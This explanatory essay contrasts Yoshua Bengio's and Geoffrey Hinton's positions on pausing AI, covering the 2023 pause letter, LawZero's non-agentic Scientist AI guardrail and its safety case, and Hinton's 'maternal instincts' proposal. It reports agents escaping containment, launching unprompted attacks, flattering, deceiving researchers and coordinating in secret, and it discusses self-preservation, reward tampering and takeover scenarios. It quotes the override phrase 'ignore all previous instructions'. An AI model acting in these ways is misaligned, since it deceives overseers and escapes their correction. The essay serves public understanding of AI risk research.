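# Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on pausing AI or making it safe

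## The 2023 pause letter: why Bengio signed and Hinton did not

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. This technique of training large neural networks on data underlies systems such as ChatGPT. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and worked at Google from 2013 to 2023. Bengio teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

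For most of their careers, both men thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023 changed their minds. Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes, but within a month or two it had impressed him. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recounted that his estimate of the time until human-level AI fell from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years. Hinton's estimate fell from between 20 and 50 years to 20 or less, according to Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*. Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, aged 75. He later told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always meant to retire at that age, but he timed his exit so that he could speak freely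 about the risks.

They repeatedly use four terms when discussing those risks. An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions to pursue goals. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal, such as staying in operation. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The basic worry is that even an agent with a harmless goal has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, and that a superintelligent agent would probably succeed.

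### The request and its outcome

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, is dated March 22, 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This was a pause in the strict sense, which halts training above a stated level of capability for a set time, whereas a slowdown only lowers the rate of improvement.

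The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the six months, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The protocols had to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Research on existing models could continue, and nobody would have to withdraw a product.

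The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on March 31, the Future of Life Institute proposed the total computation used in a training run as a workable proxy. It also conceded that the new regulators, audits and liability rules it wanted would take longer than six months to set up, and hoped that a pause would help to "channel the political will" for them. Bengio was more involved in the letter than most signatories. The institute's staff consulted him and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, while drafting it, and Bengio's name is first on the list of signatories.

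No company paused. When the six months ran out, the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, and Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described the work as "still charging ahead".

### Bengio's reasons

Bengio explained why he signed in a post on his website, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. His first reason was that AI had sped up in a way he had not foreseen, and he admitted that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. Machines could now converse well enough to pass for people, which he regarded as a critical threshold.

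His next reason was commercial. He estimated that ChatGPT had increased competitive pressure tenfold, and he feared that companies would drop the habits of openness they had built up over a decade of research. As he described it, a company that spends less on prudence and ethical oversight gets ahead, so careful companies must follow or lose ground. Bengio suspected that many people inside these companies were hoping for regulation that bound everyone equally. Hinton started from the same race between companies and drew the opposite conclusion.

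Bengio's remaining reasons were political. People could use conversational machines to manipulate public opinion, especially through disinformation. Increasingly powerful tools could also concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries, which he saw as a danger to democracy, market competition and the balance of security between states. Laws and regulatory frameworks take time to develop, so he wanted AI development to slow down and governance to speed up.

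Loss of control was only a small part of Bengio's argument. He wrote that nobody could guarantee that no one would build dangerous autonomous systems, but that it would be "technically wrong" to expect GPT-4 itself to become autonomous. He thought malicious or careless people were likely to use such tools and their successors in dangerous ways. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to effects on the far future, arguing that risks become more uncertain the further off they are.

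In his August 2023 account of why he signed, Bengio describes his concern about bad actors and what they might do to democracy and public safety. He says he learned that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable only after he had begun to read more about AI safety, so it would be a mistake to attribute his later position to him in March. By May, though, he was writing about autonomous systems at length. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* argues that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in other machines; that a computer with human-level learning would overtake people, since it can copy itself and pool the experience of all its copies; and that a superintelligent agent could therefore do catastrophic harm unless its goals strictly included human well-being. He added that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency at all, an idea that later grew into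 his LawZero and its plan for an AI that does not act. In July he told a United States Senate subcommittee that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years" (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*).

Bengio's March reasons support a slowdown with regulation better than they support the six-month pause he signed for. GPT-4 was already on the market, and a halt to training its successors would not have stopped people from using it to produce disinformation. Six months is also too short for a legislature to write and pass a law on a new technology. Bengio himself said at the press conference after the letter's release that six months was "not going to be enough" but that "we have to start somewhere", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In his post, he called the hope that the letter would persuade the technology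 giants "slim", but thought it worth starting a discussion with the whole of society anyway. He answered the charge of futility by pointing to climate change, where efforts have also disappointed but every step still reduces the damage. His case for signing rests much more on the letter's effect on public debate than on the pause's effect on AI.

### Hinton's first argument: a pause cannot happen

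Hinton gave his reasons piecemeal, to several interviewers over about nine months. He has two arguments, which people often treat as one, but the second would hold even if the first were wrong.

On May 2, 2023, the day after his departure from Google became public, Hinton told CNN that he had not signed because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't", according to Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*. He then spoke at an *MIT Technology Review* conference, where he cited competition between companies as well. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports him saying that it might be rational to stop developing AI, but that it was naive to expect this, because in a capitalist system "you can't stop Google [from] competing with Microsoft". On May 5 he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in the interview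 behind Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). By November he was also arguing that AI was too useful to stop. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he told *The New Yorker*'s Joshua Rothman that stopping might be sensible, "but it's far too late". He said a really powerful world government might conceivably stop AI, but even then people would want it too much for medicine, and armies want it as well.

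The China argument is weaker against the letter than it sounds. The signatories wanted the handful of companies able to carry out training runs above a certain level to suspend them for six months, whereas Hinton described the letter to CNN as a petition "saying we should stop working on AI". The institute replied that six months is too short for anyone else to catch up. That is plausible for a single pause, but less so if it had stretched to a year or two, as Bengio's doubts about the time needed suggest it might have.

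Max Tegmark, the physicist who is president of the institute, went further. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that lobbyists overplay the China problem. Beijing, he said, had cracked down harder on its technology companies than Washington had, and would not want one of them to build a superintelligence that could overthrow the Communist Party. His colleague Anthony Aguirre pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that a government can slow releases when it wants to. Both observations concern China's control over its own companies. Neither man had evidence on whether Beijing would hold back while American companies were ahead, or agree to inspection. Hinton was not wholly consistent on this point. At the *MIT Technology Review* conference he also said that everyone is "in the same boat" on an AI takeover and so ought to be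 able to cooperate to prevent one.

His argument from profit holds up better. He made it most fully in Toronto in February 2024, at an event of the Vector Institute, a research organisation that he advises. He said there was "too much economic gain from going fast" and, as IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* reports, gave OpenAI as an example. In his view, people there had tried to slow things down in a situation "slanted entirely in favor of safety, and profits still won". He meant the events of November 2023, when the company's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days after staff and investors revolted.

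This evidence is only suggestive. The board publicly complained that Altman had not been candid with it, so the quarrel may not have been about speed at all. OpenAI's directors also acted alone, while their competitors carried on. The signatories of the pause letter had asked all key actors to halt together, with governments compelling them if necessary, because a company that stops alone loses. We can learn a good deal from the OpenAI affair about voluntary restraint inside one company, but little about a moratorium with the force of law. The outcome of the letter is also weak evidence about such a moratorium, since no government tried to impose one.

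### Hinton's second argument: speed is the wrong question

In Toronto, Hinton said that slowing AI down "is not feasible" and "is not the main point". He thought the main point was to work out how to make AI systems benevolent, so that they would not want to take over. He considered misuse of AI by bad people a separate and more urgent problem, which benevolent design would not solve. He wanted regulation to address misuse, above all a rule against releasing the inner workings of large models for anyone to modify, a practice he compared to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack.

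The main point rests on an argument about instrumental goals, which Hinton explained to Rothman. A useful agent must be able to set its own subgoals, just as a traveller who wants to fly home adopts the subgoal of getting to an airport. Getting more control helps with nearly every goal. A capable agent will discover this, and may conclude that it would do its job better if people stopped interfering. Cutting it off from levers and buttons would not help, because it could persuade people to operate them. Designers need a way to give an agent goals that make it do useful things without ever wanting to take over, but, Hinton said, "nobody knows how to do that". When Rothman asked whether a law could forbid AI that can go wrong, Hinton agreed that engineers would not know how to obey it.

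If that is right, a pause by itself solves nothing, because the companies would resume training six months later knowing no more than before. Hinton has a point against anyone who treats delay alone as a safety measure.

Bengio and the institute, however, wanted to use the time for protocols, audits and a better understanding of the systems. Safety depends on whether researchers learn to control powerful agents before companies build them, and the odds improve if the research speeds up or the building slows down. Hinton chose to speed up the research. Slowing the building is more attractive to people who doubt that money can speed up research enough, and Bengio gave a reason for doubt in his Senate testimony. He warned that if human-level AI came within five years, scientists and regulators would most likely need significantly longer than that to deal with the threats. Hinton himself told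 CNN that he had no solution and was not clear that there was one, which, if anything, gave him more reason to want time. By February 2024 he was more hopeful and spoke of benevolent AI as something researchers could work out, well before he made his specific proposal to build AI that cares about people.

### What else Hinton said in May 2023

In the *New York Times* interview that made his departure from Google public, Hinton said that companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Prakash quotes this directly after noting that Hinton had not signed the letter. Taken literally, it is a stricter demand than Bengio's. The signatories called for a pause of at least six months, whereas Hinton wanted companies to wait until they met a condition, and by his own account nobody knew when, or whether, they would. If a government had made his demand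 law, it would have been a conditional prohibition, a ban that stays until stated conditions are met.

Four days later, on May 5, Hinton tweeted that AI promised so much benefit that its development should continue, with "comparable resources" devoted to safety. Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, treats the tweet as a clarification of Hinton's view. The two remarks are consistent only if AI can be developed without being scaled up, say by improving and applying models of the present size, and Hinton did not say that he meant this. It is simpler to suppose that the first remark was about what companies ought to do and the second was a proposal they might conceivably accept. Even the milder proposal could slow development, because a company that matched its spending on capabilities with spending on safety would need a great deal more money and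 computing power, and might take them from the training of new models.

Hinton's job at Google may also have kept him from signing at first. He was still on the company's payroll when the letter came out in March, and he later said that he could not talk about AI safety without worrying about Google's business "as long as I'm paid by Google", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. But his job cannot be the whole explanation, because three researchers at DeepMind, which belonged to the same parent company, were among the letter's prominent signatories, and Hinton went on rejecting a pause for months after he was free to endorse one.

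### What a signature is for

Bengio thought the companies were very unlikely to stop, and Hinton was certain they wouldn't. If their forecasts were so close, why did Bengio sign the letter and Hinton refuse?

Bengio's attitude was common among early signatories. In the spring of 2023 two MIT students wrote to 143 of them and received 37 replies, 21 of them interviews. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, had signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents wanted attention from developers, who might welcome an excuse to be cautious; from regulators, who could compel developers to be cautious; and from the public. The sample was small and self-selected, and the work was a course paper, but Tegmark, the letter's organiser, gave a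 similar account. He told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his key goal was to let people voice their fears without being taken for Luddites.

By that standard the letter did rather well. Within six months the US Senate had held hearings, the White House had secured voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and Britain had called an international summit on AI safety. Bengio spoke of a "groundswell of alarm" in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Another signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained there of much talk and no new laws. It is impossible to say how much of the alarm the letter caused, because millions of people were also trying ChatGPT in those months. Hinton's resignation, which let him warn of the danger without endorsing a demand he thought hopeless, also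 made headlines around the world.

An unrealistic demand can also do harm. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed, expected the reverse, and told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Neither had much evidence, but Hoffman's fear looks exaggerated, because within about two months the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a warning about extinction.

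That warning was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio are the first two signatories listed in the center's *Statement on AI Risk*. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft as signatories, but no leader from Meta.

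The center's stated purpose for the extinction statement was to open up discussion and show how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Bengio had given much the same purpose for signing the pause letter. Hinton evidently did not object to signing something to start a debate, so his refusal in March must have been about what the signatories were asking for. His conduct suggests that he would sign a judgement he believed but not a request he believed nobody could grant, though he never stated this as a general rule. Bengio was willing to sign both. The extinction statement gained its wide support by requiring nothing of anyone, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the 2026 calls to slow down were demands again, and by then Hinton was among those making them.

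## Bengio's LawZero and its plan for an AI that does not act

### Why Bengio expects agents to misbehave

When Bengio signed the pause letter, he worried mostly about what people would do with AI. By 2026 he also had an explanation of why AI agents cause harm that nobody intended. In several incidents, agents had escaped their containment or launched cyberattacks without instructions. On September 11 of that year, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traced this behaviour to the two stages in which companies train their models.

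In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate human writing. People wrote that text while pursuing goals, and much of it concerns survival and control over one's circumstances, so the model also learns to reproduce patterns of goal-seeking. The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Engineers reward correct answers to checkable problems, completed tasks, and replies that human raters like, and adjust the model to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Bengio argues that after training, the model keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming.

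Training of this kind can produce goals that no engineer chose. Raters often prefer flattery to an unwelcome truth, so a model that learns from their approval learns to flatter. A model may also learn to seek to stay in operation because doing so helps it achieve other goals, and imitating human text may strengthen this tendency. Bengio similarly explains that agents coordinate because, when their goals overlap, each does better by communicating with the others. He adds that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand for how a trained system behaves and imply nothing about consciousness.

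Bengio bases his forecast on treating such a model as an approximate search for the actions most likely to achieve its goals. A larger model that trains for longer searches better, so he expects misbehaviour to grow more severe with capability unless companies change the principles of training. He calls all this a set of hypotheses. Better search also makes a model better at what its trainers intended, so the forecast holds only if the rewards keep differing from what people want.

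Bengio had defended that premise a year and a half earlier in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares setting a goal for an AI to writing a law, because nobody can list every case in advance and people with something to gain look for loopholes. Even if engineers specify a goal perfectly, the model may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour during testing but different behaviour afterwards. A capable agent could also take over the mechanism that dispenses its rewards and then stop anyone from taking it back. Michael Cohen, the second author, had shown with two others in 2022 that this strategy, where feasible, is the best way to maximise reward. These arguments make a lasting gap between rewards and human wishes plausible, but they do not establish how large the gap will be in the models that companies train.

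### From a proposal to an organisation

Bengio's remedy is to train a non-agentic AI, one that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. He raised the idea in a 2023 post, *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?*, and developed it with colleagues in 2025 under the name Scientist AI. The system would estimate how probable statements are. The proposal relies on intelligence being separable from agency. Bengio thinks an AI could model agents without being one, just as a psychologist can understand how con artists work without becoming one.

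Bengio and his co-authors foresee three uses. Scientists could use the system to suggest hypotheses and help design experiments, in medicine for instance. Safety researchers could use it to study how to build superintelligence more safely. It could also serve as a guardrail, a separate system that checks an agent's proposed action and can block it. The guardrail matters most to the argument over pausing, because Bengio designed it for a world in which companies have built powerful agents anyway.

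In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. According to Fortune (2025), he was responding to evidence that leading models were learning to deceive, cheat, hack and preserve themselves. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, reports that LawZero had US$30 million in funding at launch and more than US$35 million by August. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives the launch figure as $40 million without naming a currency. This is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars, since US$30 million is about C$41 million at the exchange rate in Bloomberg's *Canada Funds Quantum Firms to Keep Them From Flocking to US* (2025).

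In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip designer Nvidia. In September it announced that the two governments would provide up to C$300 million (about US$218 million at the same exchange rate), roughly seven times its funding at launch. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. LawZero may receive less than C$300 million, since the announcement said "up to", although The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) describes the full amount as already received.

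### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and keeps many of them at once, where a less cautious system would settle on the best one. Each theory has a weight, which is the probability that it is true. Simpler theories start with more weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then shifts weight towards the theories that fit the data well. The other part, an inference machine, uses the weighted theories to answer questions with probabilities. A guardrail needs to know how likely an action is to cause harm, and the calculation is a weighted average:

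P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ stands for a sum over all the theories. P(theory | data) is the weight of a theory, and P(harm | theory, action) is the chance that the action does harm if that theory is true.

Suppose an agent running a chemical plant proposes to change a setting, and three theories of how the plant works fit the data.

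| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if true | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0300 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.0327 |

With a limit of 0.01, the guardrail blocks the action, even though the risk is only one in a thousand if theory A is true. An AI that relied on its best guess would have gone ahead. Theory C is the least likely of the three, but it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the estimated risk. If new data reduced its weight to less than about 0.024, and A and B kept their relative weights, the estimated risk would fall below the limit and the guardrail would allow the action. The protection depends on the world model including theory C, because a danger that the model leaves out adds nothing to the estimate.

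No computer can list every theory of the world, so LawZero plans to train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate the weighted average directly. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, for which the Predictor returns a probability of 0.05. For harder questions, a companion model, the Explainer, would propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor would estimate the probability of each statement and use these estimates to reach its answer, and people could inspect the steps.

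The training differs from that of ordinary models on both points in Bengio's diagnosis. To prevent imitation, software would sort the training data into facts and claims. Measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs would count as facts. The software would record everything else as something a particular person said at a particular time. From a Flat Earth website, the Predictor would learn only that its writers made those claims, and it would have to estimate separately whether the claims are true. A command such as "ignore all previous instructions" would also become a fact about what someone wrote. LawZero hopes this would weaken many familiar tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

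To remove the influence of reward, LawZero requires that training never depend on the consequences of the Predictor's answers, a property it calls consequence-invariance. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then throws the game to be proved right. Training only on a fixed set of past data doesn't reward the Predictor for making its predictions come true. The rule also forbids engineers from choosing between versions of the Predictor based on how well each performed in use. This will be hard to follow once LawZero has customers, because companies normally improve products by comparing versions in use.

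The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, and the guardrail relies on this. If a user asked whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin, the Predictor might put the chance at 55 percent. The guardrail would then use the Predictor to estimate the chance that releasing this number would lead to a harm on the designers' list, say 30 percent. It would compare that with the risk of giving no answer. In this example, releasing the number would add far too much risk, so the guardrail would withhold it.

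### What the 2026 safety case proves

Even if the training method is honest, training is partly random and might produce a harmful Predictor by accident. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to show that this is very unlikely. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it with its guardrail raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a fixed tolerance, compared with a system that never answers. A dangerous Predictor must underestimate the harm from the answers that raise those odds, because otherwise the guardrail would block them.

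They group all possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, a score for how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal weighted average. Their theorem puts a ceiling on the risk:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the share of dangerous Predictors in the worst band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. As an invented example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

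The proof takes a few lines. A trained Predictor must be in some band, and the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the dangerous share across all bands cannot exceed that bound either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one assumes C_bad is finite. The dispute is over whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

For R_shell they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot does severe psychological damage to 100 users through 100 critical replies to each, and the guardrail wrongly approves all 10,000. If one in a hundred Predictors in a band makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful, because a network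 that underestimates one kind of psychological harm will probably do so in thousands of similar conversations. If a single fault caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to one in a hundred. Bengio and his co-authors reply that such broad errors tend to move a Predictor into a different band, but that does not help much with this version of the theorem, because R_shell comes from the worst band.

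Their argument about C_bad is better. Training gives no reward for consequences, so nothing in it directly favours the few Predictors whose errors add up to a harmful plan. They make this precise with a symmetry. If the evidence cannot distinguish two possible futures, swapping them should make no difference to training. In a toy example, a number moves one step left or right each round, and the published forecast affects the odds. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because the mirror-image rule would steer it to −5. They admit that it could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, and that the symmetry is hard to test from the outside.

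The theorem compares the Predictor with the best estimate from the available data, so if the data do not reveal a hazard, an honest Predictor will miss it too. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or groups of interacting Predictors. The software for separating facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements. A network might contain knowledge that never appears in its stated reasoning, a problem the authors have only partly solved.

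The safety case proposes training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, describes the chance of a dangerous system as "extremely small" under stated conditions and denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety. The mathematics supports the weaker claim that the chance is small if R_shell and C_bad are both small, and neither can yet be calculated directly.

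### Objections to non-agentic AI

Anyone with a good predictor can build an agent out of it. A short program could use the predictor to find which of a thousand actions is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and repeat. Bengio does not deny this, and in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) he presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents. LawZero describes agentic extensions as its current direction of research. Bengio argues that such an agent's goals would be in program code that people can read and audit, and that the guardrail would check each step, whereas today's agents acquire goals in training and nobody can read those goals. This is an advantage for a careful developer, but a careless or malicious one could remove the guardrail and keep the Predictor, so LawZero would have to control who gets access to it. *AI Safety* (2026)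 likewise treats Scientist AI as one component, which needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

Agents also earn more than predictors, because customers pay for finished work. LawZero could still earn money by selling its guardrail to businesses that already use agents. Be Giant names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the systems the guardrail would monitor. A hospital or a bank might well pay for that. But somebody must choose the limit, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to choose a loose one. If the operator of the chemical plant raised the limit from 0.01 to 0.05, the guardrail would approve the change it had blocked. Hinton's point about profit applies here too. Public money can pay for a guardrail, but it takes a law to make companies use one and keep its limits strict.

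The guardrail needs a definition of harm, which is hard to write. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to the designers and concede that one able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They reply that the definition can be imperfect because the Predictor is not trained to achieve or avoid the harm, and that the Predictor can allow for several interpretations of an ambiguous definition. This reply works for a Predictor that answers questions, but it is much weaker when the guardrail checks a powerful agent, which may search for actions that achieve its goal and still pass the check. Any gap in the definition is then a loophole of the kind Bengio warned about in 2025.

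The guardrail may also be slower or weaker than the agent it checks. The Predictor can answer quickly, but the authors expect quick answers to be less reliable on unfamiliar questions, such as those raised by a dangerous new plan. Working through explanations takes longer, which matters if an agent takes thousands of actions an hour. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer and more accurate. The guardrail can also refuse when it is unsure, but refusal is safe only where doing nothing is safe. An agent managing a power grid or a patient's treatment needs some other cautious default. A series of steps that each pass the check can also add up to a disaster. The safety case requires a limit on the risk of the whole series, but the authors leave open how to enforce it.

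### Why the plan needs time

LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. Before Scientist AI can do what Bengio wants, LawZero has to build the software that separates facts from claims, train a Predictor without starting from an existing language model, and test the assumptions of the safety case. Meanwhile, the companies are improving their agents, and each improvement makes LawZero's task harder if a guardrail has to understand an agent's plans to judge them.

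Bengio said in his Senate testimony that he worried research might not keep up. That worry therefore applies to his own plan and gives him a practical reason to want AI to develop more slowly. In his September 2026 post, he wrote that the present course could be corrected "with effective governance and a different training framework", which makes regulation and Scientist AI parts of one plan.

A strict pause would hinder Bengio's plan, because a Predictor good enough to check the most capable agents would probably need a very large training run, which the pause would stop. The plan would be easier to carry out under a slowdown, or under a rule that restricted agents but exempted non-agentic systems.

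## Hinton's proposal to build AI that cares about people

Bengio thinks the AI that people trust most should have no goals. Hinton expects companies to build powerful agents even if they are advised not to, so he asks what goals those agents should have.

### Why Hinton expects AI to take control

Hinton gave the current form of his argument in a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*. Ma (2026) quotes the interview at length in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Hinton's example is an agent told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realize that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in, and so probably didn't mean for it to get rid of them.

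Greater intelligence therefore makes an agent less likely to misunderstand its instructions. But an agent can understand what people want without wanting it too, and Hinton says that present systems mainly aim "to achieve whatever goal you give them". Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, as he argued in 2023. He expects that a system much smarter than people will often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done". This could happen even if nobody gave it a harmful order.

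As evidence, he cited an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their task was to work out how to exploit a software flaw. They also worked out how to collaborate, and they hid what they were doing from the researchers. The incident is good evidence that agents adopt subgoals nobody gave them, but weaker evidence that they would seize lasting control, because the deception served the task they already had.

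Hinton also argues that people could not restrain such a system, because there is hardly any precedent for a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected this on Twitter, where, Futurism reported, he pointed out that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are. He also argued that evolution gave humans their drives for dominance and submission, and that designers can choose an AI's drives.

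LeCun's examples are real, but a minister is only a little less intelligent than her adviser, and she can dismiss him. Hinton's argument also does not depend on AI having an evolved urge to dominate. An agent whose only goal was to reduce carbon dioxide would still do better if it controlled the power stations.

### The 10% to 20% estimate

Hinton often puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. In a podcast interview that Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he called this "just gut". The extremes, in his view, were people who put the chance below 1% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton thought the truth lay somewhere between them but said he did not know where. In August 2026 he told CNN that such estimates are a "wild guess", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

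Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, attacked the figure on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast on September 23, 2026. He said it had no grounding in science or research, and that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and brought up Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, which proved wrong. Two days before the podcast, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) quoted him as giving a "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030.

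Huang is right that no data yield a figure of 10%, and Hinton agrees. Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists is a fair reason to distrust his forecasts of when AI will replace people. But he has also erred in the other direction, since until 2023 he thought human-level AI was much further off than he does now. Huang's zero has no better grounding than Hinton's range, and it is bolder because it rules out every route to disaster. The two figures do not strictly conflict, though, because Huang's covers about four years and Hinton's covers decades.

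Hinton answered in a *Guardian* interview on October 13. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). If someone told you that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

This is a good reply, because the decision is the same over a wide range of numbers. A precaution is worth taking if

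reduction in the chance of disaster × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

There are about 8 billion people, so a precaution that removed a 10% chance of extinction would save 800 million lives on average. If the true chance were 0.1%, it would still save 8 million. Even someone who thinks Hinton is a hundred times too pessimistic therefore has reason to make large sacrifices for safety, if the precaution works.

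Hinton's gut estimate cannot show whether his proposal would work, or whether the risk has risen since last year. He gave the same range in June 2025 and October 2026, although he had since watched agents do things that people once dismissed as science fiction. It also isn't clear what the range refers to. Constantin describes it as the chance of extinction in the coming decades, but Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, describes it as the chance once superintelligence exists. If Hinton means the second, and superintelligence has an even chance of arriving, the overall risk is half as large. He also told his podcast host that the figure allows for human ingenuity, so it includes some hope that researchers will find a solution.

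The bus comparison has its own weakness. A passenger who hears the odds can stay at home, which for AI would mean not building superintelligence at all. Hinton's view is closer to repairing the bus before anyone boards, since a week after the *Guardian* interview he argued that AI's benefits are too great to abandon it.

### "Maternal instincts"

Hinton presented his proposal in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He again started from AI's subgoals of survival and control, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he concluded that trying to keep such machines permanently subservient will fail. The only example he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its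 mother. He therefore wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it would protect people even when it could easily overpower them. Illuminem quotes him as saying that "if it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me".

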